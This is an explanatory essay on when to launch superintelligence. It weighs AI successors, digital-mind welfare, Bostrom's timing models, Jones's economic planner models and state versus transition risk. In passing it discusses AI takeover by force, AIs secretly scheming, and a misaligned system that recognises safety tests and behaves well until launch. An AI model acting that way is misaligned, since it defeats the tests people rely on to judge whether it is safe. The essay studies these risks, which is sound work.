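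One reply is that the AIs may not be conscious. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) distinguishes consciousness from sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. An AI could perhaps outthink every human and have neither. It could also be conscious but not sentient, in which case, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes, it might still not matter morally for its own sake. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI successors would have no welfare, their future would have to be worth twice as much as ours in the other half of cases to equal ours in expected value.

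Barnett answers that many of the people who worry most about AI risk are functionalists, who think a mind depends on how a system works, regardless of what it is made of. On that view, advanced AIs may well be conscious. He also thinks that having complex preferences could be enough for an AI to matter morally. Both claims are debated in philosophy, but he is right that someone whose case for delay depends on AIs being unconscious ought to say so.

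Even conscious AIs might not care about the right things. Suppose most of the value in a very advanced civilization would come from deliberate efforts to create it, and only a little as a by-product of other activity. An AI that took over to pursue some unrelated goal would then create comparatively little value, because it would spend the galaxy's resources on that goal and any happiness would be incidental. An AI that seizes power by force is also unlikely to be the most decent successor people could have made with more time and care.

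In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) roughly estimates how large the difference could be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run according to a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10 percent of the value of the best possible world. A world that nobody steers towards any particular values would have less than 10 percent of that, so under 1 percent of the best. These guesses don't settle the question in favour of humans. Bentham's Bulldog expects a future under human control to be unguided too, so the choice between people and misaligned AIs might be between two futures that both lose nearly all the possible value.

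He wants AIs that reason carefully about ethics to make most of the important decisions. But first he wants strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming and a record of good decisions when less is at stake. He is wary of short-term measures that could prevent the handover altogether. Still, his conditions give even a supporter of an AI-run future a reason to accept some delay.

The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Barnett says that without evidence about what future AIs will value, we have no more reason to assume they would do worse than humans than better. His critics answer that we know humans have lives that matter and at least sometimes care about others, while we know neither about the AIs. They think the claim that an AI civilization would be about as good as ours is a strong one that its supporters need to back up.

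Even if Barnett is right that we are completely ignorant, delay and haste aren't equally good bets. People who wait can study AI minds and hand over control later, whereas they probably couldn't take control back from a superintelligence. If waiting ten years loses a hundred-millionth of the future's value, even a small chance of learning something decisive would justify the wait. Barnett replies that waiting could entrench human control, which would be a serious mistake if AIs would do better. The argument from learning also depends on people being willing to act on what they learn, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that they would.

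### Digital minds as future people

The future people in Bostrom's larger estimate are all minds running on computers. A total utilitarian who accepts that estimate also accepts that AIs, or beings much like them, could make up nearly everyone a delay affects.

Their lives might also be much better than ours. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have written about digital "super-beneficiaries", beings that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to utilitarianism, warns that people in AI companies who take this idea seriously might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Such people might not protect humanity if doing so reduced total well-being. But their theory gives them very little reason to hurry, because it is worth waiting a few decades to make sure that the AIs really are blissful.

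People don't have to disappear for these minds to exist, since a civilization under human control could create them too. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a division in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep 0.01 percent. If welfare rises in proportion to resources, leaving humans that share reduces total welfare by at most one part in 10,000. The critics at AI Frontiers reply that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would probably choose the AIs.

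Digital minds could also suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious AIs could cause an "explosion" of artificial suffering, because people can copy them and run them at high speed. It also points out that one widely used model might be many beings, perhaps one for every active conversation. If so, a company could create millions of them in a day without knowing whether it had created any.

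If these lives contain more suffering than happiness, k can fall below zero, which would make a takeover worse than extinction. At k = −1, where the takeover creates as much disvalue as the good future would have had value, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of 20 million years. The future could also be worse than extinction without misaligned AI, if companies filled data centres with suffering minds while every system did exactly what its developers wanted. An earlier launch would then only start the suffering sooner. A delay would help these minds if people used it to find out which systems can suffer and how to build ones that don't. But if alignment researchers spent it all on making AIs more obedient, the minds might be no better off.

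## How much risk should people alive today accept for their own sake?

A total utilitarian worries about waiting mainly because something other than AI might destroy humanity in the meantime. People alive today also risk dying of ordinary causes before AI can help them, which is far more likely than such a catastrophe. If only their interests count, as on a person-affecting view, there is much more reason to hurry. Bostrom tries to work out how much more in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

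Opponents of building AGI sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without it, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gets many more years in better health. She might do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she could die before then.

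The patient, however, chooses for herself and risks only her own life, whereas developers who launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replies to this kind of complaint that people can study how a choice would affect various interests without first settling who ought to make it.

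### Launch now or never

The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who kept that death rate forever would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

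(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as x is below about 97 percent.

To allow for changes in the quality of life, let m₀ be the mortality hazard before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent a year) and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching beats never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If life after launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent. The limit is 33 percent if AI only extends remaining life from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality.

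But these limits apply only to the choice between launching now and never launching. A heart patient might prefer a very dangerous operation to none, and still be foolish to have it today if a much safer one will be available next year.

### How long to wait

The next model lets people choose the launch date. Suppose that safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe at launch by a fixed fraction g each year, so that with g = 10 percent, a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. Bostrom writes the risk at time t as

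p(t) = p₀e^(−rt),

where p₀ is the risk if AI launched today and r = −ln(1 − g) is the continuous version of the yearly fall. For g = 10 percent, r is about 0.105. If launch happens at time t, the average person alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

more years. The part before the plus sign is the life they can expect before launch. The part after it is the chance that they are still alive at launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years they then gain. E(t) is greatest at

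t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where t* is the best waiting time in years and ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now.

The result is easier to follow as a rule about risk. People should keep waiting until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

and then launch. With safety improving by 10 percent a year, p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes about 9.4 years to fall that far.

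When the risk of dying from the launch is 18.6 percent, another year of work would lower it by a little under two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had about an 81 percent chance of surviving the launch. Those deaths would therefore reduce the average person's chance of a very long life by about two percentage points, slightly more than the gain in safety.

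In this model, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait. The others would face a much safer launch, and average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching at once and 40 for never launching.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20 percent | Wait from 50 percent | Wait from 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none | none | 14.3 years |
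| 10 percent | 18.6 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours a short wait because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because researchers soon finish most of the work. The wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If safety doesn't improve at all, r is zero and the threshold returns to the simpler model's 97 percent.

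Bostrom credits Binder with an earlier model of this kind, from 2021. Like the total utilitarian's version of the choice, it weighs launch risk against other threats to humanity's survival, not against the deaths of particular people. The best time to launch is when a year's delay would raise the chance of a safe launch by a proportion equal to the yearly background risk. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch once launch risk is just under 1 percent.

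The person-affecting threshold is about twenty times higher, even though the reasoning is nearly the same, because waiting is riskier for individuals than for humanity as a whole. Humanity has perhaps a 0.1 percent chance of ending in a given year, while each person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5 percent chance of dying.

### How many people die while waiting?

That 2.5 percent annual hazard is too high. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, it implies roughly 200 million deaths a year, about three times the UN's figure of 63.6 million for 2026. The real hazard is about 0.75 percent. This check is not in Bostrom's paper.

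The mistake comes from turning an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly chance of death. Most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die in the next ten, and much more likely to die in the decades after that. A constant yearly chance gives the right average but puts far too many deaths early, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The mistake doesn't affect the 97 percent figure, which depends only on the average.

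If m₀ is 0.75 percent and everything else stays the same, the threshold is

(0.0075 − 0.0007)/(0.0075 + 0.1054),

or about 6 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the risk would take about 20 years to fall that far.

Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will age and a larger share of them will die each year, which raises the threshold. If their annual death rate had reached 1 percent, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and the risk would fall to that level after about 17 years. If people born during the wait also count, the threshold should rise more slowly, because they are young and lower the average death rate.

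If the only goal is for people now alive to live as long as possible, assuming a realistic death rate cuts the acceptable risk by more than half and adds most of a decade to the wait. The acceptable risk at launch is still far above the roughly 1 percent in Binder's example.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

People may care less about years of life that are far away. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate ρ, which gives later years less weight purely because they are later. The chance of not living to see them is already in the mortality hazard. The launch threshold becomes

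p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

With a discount rate (ρ) of 3 percent a year, the threshold falls from 18.6 to 15.1 percent, and the wait starting from 50 percent risk grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting has a bigger effect when safety improves slowly. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, this discount rate changes the best choice at 50 percent risk from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

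Discounting future years lowers the acceptable risk because most of the benefit lies far in the future. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about as much as 33 years in the present, and the 40 years people would otherwise expect are worth about 18. An immediate launch is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent, compared with 97 percent without discounting.

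Life after a successful launch might also be better. If it is twice as good, with the same 3 percent discount rate, the threshold rises to 24.7 percent and the wait falls to 6.7 years. Further improvements have less and less effect. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, people starting from a 50 percent risk would still do best to wait about three and a half years, because that wait gives them the best chance of living to see it.

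Impatient people wait longer to launch if life afterward is merely longer, but a large enough improvement in its quality makes them wait less, because they want the better life to start soon. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

The models so far also treat 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Most people would probably value ten extra years more if they would otherwise die at 30 than if they would otherwise die at 1,390, and few would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Bostrom allows for this with the utility function

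u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where x is a person's total discounted and quality-adjusted years of life, and γ measures how averse they are to risk. He takes γ = 0.26 from research on how people value length of life.

| Assumptions (risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 9.4 years | 18.6 percent |
| With a 3 percent discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1 percent |
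| And life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7 percent |
| And risk aversion (γ = 0.26) | 8.4 years | 20.6 percent |

This is mild caution. Someone with γ = 0.26 would be indifferent between keeping their current life and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of doubling x and a 40 percent chance of immediate death. Anyone who finds that gamble reckless should wait longer than the last row of the table shows.

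All four rows use Bostrom's hazard of 2.5 percent. Today's death rate makes less difference once the model includes discounting and better lives, because impatience is then much of the reason to hurry. With a hazard of 0.75 percent, the threshold in the third row falls from 24.7 to about 15.5 percent. The 6 percent threshold applies to people who care about length of life and don't discount it.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

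Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can first study the real system, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives, when it is about 39 percent. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for three or four months, to about 27 percent, and by 25 percent over the next year, to about 20 percent. After that, it falls by 5 percent a year for five years and by 2 percent a year from then on. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 20 percent, 1.3 years after AGI becomes available.

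The launch threshold, meaning the highest acceptable risk, rises when safety improves more slowly. Leaving risk aversion aside, the threshold is about 12 percent while safety is improving by 25 percent a year, so waiting is still worthwhile. Once progress slows to 5 percent a year, the threshold rises to about 37 percent, and the system's risk is already well below that. A rational person can therefore refuse to launch at 21 percent risk and agree at 20 percent, because the next year of work will reduce the risk by much less than the last one did.

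If people can also choose how quickly AGI arrives, the best policy in the model is to skip the five years before AGI and keep only the 1.3-year pause, because safety improves fastest during the pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This changes when the risk is very high. At a starting risk of 95 percent, the best launch date in this scenario is five years after AGI would have arrived by default.

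Skipping the five years raises the launch risk from 20 percent to 26, and whether that is worth accepting depends heavily on the death rate. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, a person alive today has about a 72 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch if AI launches after 1.3 years, and 68 percent if it launches after 6.3. At today's death rate the chances are 73 and 76 percent, so the later launch is better for survival. In this scenario it doesn't matter whether the extra five years come before or after AGI, since safety improves by 5 percent a year in both periods. So getting to AGI quickly can still be sensible, but the pause afterwards should perhaps be years longer than the model recommends.

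The death rate might also change once AGI is close. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be for the worse, since AI could help people make bioweapons or start a war faster than new drugs could get through clinical trials. If AGI were available now at a risk of 20 percent, doubling the death rate would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't depend on AGI would lengthen the best pause. If the treatment cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, and the risk started at 50 percent, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

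Researchers may be able to test a system as well as improve it. In the last of the models, people don't know how risky the AGI is when it first appears. They consider seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent equally likely, and run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, for example, fails the test 30 percent of the time. People decide after each result whether to launch or keep working, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

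In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI and lowers the average risk from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk, because people don't wait as long to launch systems that keep passing the tests. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but by less than 4 percent.

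The gains are small partly because the tests are weak. If a system is equally likely to have a 10 or a 20 percent risk, passing one test raises the chance that it is the safer one from 50 to only 53 percent. A misaligned system that recognized the test and behaved well until launch would make the results even less informative. Bostrom stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

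### How much depends on 1,400 years?

When Bostrom posted the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary. The reader argued that if the figure were a million or a billion years, launching immediately would be the best choice under the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point, and that under his fuller models, launching immediately is not always the best choice in such cases, even if people could live for a billion years.

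In the basic timing model, an unlimited lifespan makes m₁ zero and raises the launch threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. A longer life makes it more important to reach the launch alive but also more important that the launch succeeds, and the two effects nearly cancel out. A much smaller benefit would change the threshold more. If AI gave people an average of 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be about 6 percent, and the wait from 50 percent would be about 19 years.

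Another reader asked why everyone should expect to get the treatment. If only one person in ten got it and the rest kept their remaining 40 years, the average would be 176 years, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97 to 77 percent. The average also doesn't show how unequal the gamble would be, since nine people in ten would risk their lives and gain nothing.

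Several readers wanted more attention to other ways of living longer, such as cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) or ordinary research on ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good reason to wait longer for AI, but noted that research on ageing has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. His models show how a fall in the death rate would change the best length for a pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is without AGI. For someone aged 30, that probability could matter as much as anything else in the calculation.

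The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. One reader worried about AI that obeys a few powerful people and traps everyone else in servitude. If a failed launch would be as bad for people as a successful one would be good, the launch threshold in the basic model would halve, to about 9 percent.

### What people want besides a long life

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

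Bostrom replied that he thinks the effects of concern for relatives might roughly balance, since a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world, much of which is already a mystery to most of them. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had planned but set aside.

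That leaves out the most important of these wishes, which is for humanity to continue after one's own death. Love for a grandmother and love for a grandchild may balance, but someone with this wish has a reason to avoid extinction that isn't offset by anyone's shorter life expectancy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, put the objection much more harshly. He compared the paper's perspective to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care how many others they kill to avoid it. He also argued that the same analysis would have had earlier generations risk everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Under the go/no-go model, that gamble wouldn't be worth taking, because the chance of success must be at least 3 percent. But medieval peasants with 40 years left would have gained life expectancy from a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of living for 1,400 years,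 and most people would be glad the peasants never had that choice.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure about ethics lets several theories influence their decisions. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out once everyone now alive has lived happily.

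Another reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who think only of themselves wait eight months before launch and can expect to live about 1,120 years. Making the sacrifice extends the wait to 11 years, reduces life expectancy to about 1,008 years, and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 18.6 to about 6 percent. In every case in Bostrom's original table, the same sacrifice delays the launch by at least four years.

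Even a small concern for humanity's survival greatly reduces the risk people should accept. Near the best launch date, launching a few years earlier or later makes little difference to life expectancy, because the lives lost to waiting and the lives saved by greater safety almost balance. But the risk of extinction keeps falling with each year of delay.

### Is a 97 percent risk acceptable?

The figure from the go/no-go model is easy to quote out of context. In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader pointed out that, in this model, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would be exactly as good as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet it would leave survivors who could have children, so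 anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable". The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy, and it ignores risk aversion and how the benefits are distributed. He added that killing a randomly chosen part of the population might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers came out the same.

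This is a fair defence of the simple model, but the comparison also applies to the later models. At the 18.6 percent threshold, the basic timing model treats a launch that might kill everyone the same as one that will certainly kill nearly one person in five. People who would refuse to kill 1.5 billion others in exchange for longer lives need another reason to accept the gamble.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because nobody can simply choose the launch date and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Kulveit predicted that people would cite the paper in favour of acceleration anyway, and Bostrom conceded this was plausible.

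### What greater safety is worth to people now alive

Reducing the risk of extinction can be a good use of money even if nobody cares about future generations. Lewis (2018) made a rough estimate of how cost-effective this would be in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone died at once they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and, following earlier research, that spending a billion dollars a year would lower that risk by a hundredth.

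On these assumptions, saving a year of life costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with an average of about $9,200. Lewis concludes that this is worse value than the best global health charities but better than much of what rich countries spend on health care. The result depends heavily on how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. One reply to the post assumed a 10 percent risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, which an extra billion dollars of safety research would cut to 9.9 percent. Saving a life would then cost $125, far below the $3,000 to $7,000 or more that the reply gave for a leading malaria charity.

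Lewis left very long lives out of the estimate. If a successful launch would give people 1,400 years each, lowering the launch risk by one percentage point would give each person alive 14 more expected years, or about 116 billion years of life in total. That is nearly half the loss Lewis estimated from extinction. So assuming very long lives gives people alive today a reason to hurry, but it also makes safety research extremely valuable to them.

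Faster safety research would make the best launch date earlier. In the basic timing model with a starting risk of 50 percent, suppose researchers could lower the risk by 20 percent a year instead of 10. The best wait would fall from 9.4 years to 7.3, the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 percent to 9.8 percent, and average life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to almost 1,060.

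## How much risk would an economist's planner accept for growth?

Bostrom's models measure the benefits of AI mostly in years of life. Economists usually start with income and ask how much danger people should accept in return for getting richer. They imagine a "social planner" who controls the whole economy and tries to maximise total expected welfare. Working out what this planner would choose makes it easy to see which assumptions favour speed and which favour caution.

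### A dangerous technology that makes people richer

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate. It also has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run it. Consumption rises from c₀ to

c = c₀e^(gT),

where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. So T is really a measure of how far people push the technology.

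The planner should keep going as long as

v(c) < g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the 2023 working paper, which gives the numbers used here, Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10 and the AI is worth running. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5 and the planner should never switch it on. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

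### How fast extra consumption loses value

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. How quickly it rises depends on the utility function, which for γ above 1 is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ).

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. (Bostrom's γ measured this for extra years of life.) If γ is 1, the last term becomes the logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare never exceeds ū.

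If γ = 2 and consumption is measured so that the American average today is 1, then v(c) = ūc − 1. Since v is 6 today, ū must be 7. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the planner stops when 7c − 1 = 10. At that point c = 11/7, or 57 percent more consumption than today. Reaching it takes about 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

With γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, and it reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. The planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

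| γ | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2 percent |

Jones finds risk-aversion values of 1 or below unappealing, because a planner who held them would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Macroeconomists often use a value of about 1.5. At that value, the planner in this model would run the AI for about eight years and accept a total extinction risk of about 8 percent.

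The value of γ also matters in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, which includes a case where the danger rises with consumption up to a limit. If γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If γ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends heavily on the size of the speedup.

### Why longer lives change the answer

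Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. If people adopt AI, there is a probability δ that everyone dies immediately. Otherwise consumption grows by 10 percent a year forever, instead of 2 percent. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year, net of births, and people also die of ordinary causes at 1 percent a year, so future welfare loses weight at a combined rate r of 2 percent. For γ = 2, total welfare per person alive today is

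W = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

Without AI, W is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI, it is 350 − 8.3, or about 342. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × 342 is more than 325, which requires the risk, δ, to be below 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise W only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the combined rate r falls to 1.5 percent, W rises to about 458, and the acceptable risk increases to 29 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives, since the planner would still accept a risk of about 26 percent if AI halved the death rate and did nothing for growth.

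Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units". Both give people more years of life, whereas extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich. Bostrom's thresholds were so high for the same reason. An economist who expects AI mainly to bring cheaper goods should be much more cautious than one who expects it to slow ageing.

Lowering the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. That second result partly depends on assuming a constant birth rate, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones also tries a version with a fixed number of births each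 year, in which doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. But if resources limit how many people can live at once, as in Bostrom's estimate for the supercluster, longer lives would mean fewer births rather than more people, and a total utilitarian would have much less reason to accept the risk.

Like Bostrom's 97 percent, these limits apply only if people must adopt AI now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden's online summary and extension of Jones's paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of a pause. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code missed the best choice in some cases because of an error, and with new code a pause is sometimes optimal.

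A planner who can wait for the launch risk to fall should accept much less of it. Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent a year, as in Bostrom's basic example. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, the planner should then wait until the risk is about 1.6 percent, instead of launching at anything below 4.9 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the threshold is about 5 percent instead of 29 percent.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

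A planner can also pay to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified. That is the value of removing the whole risk, and removing half of it would be worth half as much.

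Governments have accepted economic losses to address a risk of death before. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

His full model also allows for uncertainty about how well safety spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. Some cases justify far more. Klement's investment newsletter *Preventing the terminator scenario* puts the figure at 8.3 percent when the risk is half that of the main scenario, and at 5.9 percent when spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half. The figure rises to 29.5 percent when later generations also count.

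Like Lewis's estimate, these sums depend heavily on how much risk the money would remove, but the case for spending doesn't require concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that standard cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* also concludes that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety.

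### Danger that comes with time and danger that comes with progress

In Jones's models, humanity is perfectly safe if it leaves AI alone. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner think this leaves out an important danger of staying at the current level of technology. Their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) distinguishes state risk, which people face for as long as they live with a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. Nuclear arsenals are mainly a state risk, since each year with them brings another chance of war, while launching a superintelligence that might be misaligned is mainly a transition risk.

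Faster progress reduces state risk if it gets people through a dangerous period sooner. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe for a century, until better technology removes the danger. Its chance of survival is about 90.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 95.1 percent. If progress stopped during the dangerous period, the yearly risk would continue indefinitely and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

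With transition risk, what matters is how the danger changes with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly danger proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The total danger of reaching a given level of technology is then proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, each new technology is equally dangerous however quickly people develop it, so going faster doesn't change the total danger. Jones makes this assumption in the first model. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed makes the total danger about 41 percent larger, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed makes the total danger about 29 percent smaller.

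The December 2025 version of the paper considers both kinds of risk and concludes that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. But a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that growth can be too fast for safety if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. Some growth is still better than none as long as there is any state risk. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI and finds that steadily slowing capability research raises total risk if safety research achieves nothing.

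Growth may also make people more willing to give up consumption for safety. In the 2024 version, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless the planner gives up some consumption to reduce the danger. The planner gives up little while society is poor and people badly need the consumption, but a lot once society is rich, so the danger first rises and then falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if γ is above 1, so that the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer.

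Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with γ = 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1 percent a year, which keeps rising for about another 25 years. In their simulation, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years. If the leap came from an AI with more than about a 1.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, humanity's overall chance of survival would fall.

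The result also applies only when all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and survival, which had been possible, becomes impossible. People who want to delay AI usually fear something like this, since alignment research and new institutions may need more time than faster AI development would allow. The objection is weaker if AI speeds up safety research just as much.

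Another assumption is that governments respond sensibly to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this figure leaves out a lot, such as the cost of regulation, but 1 percent of American GDP alone is about $300 billion. If governments keep doing so much less than a planner would, getting richer sooner may not make people much safer.

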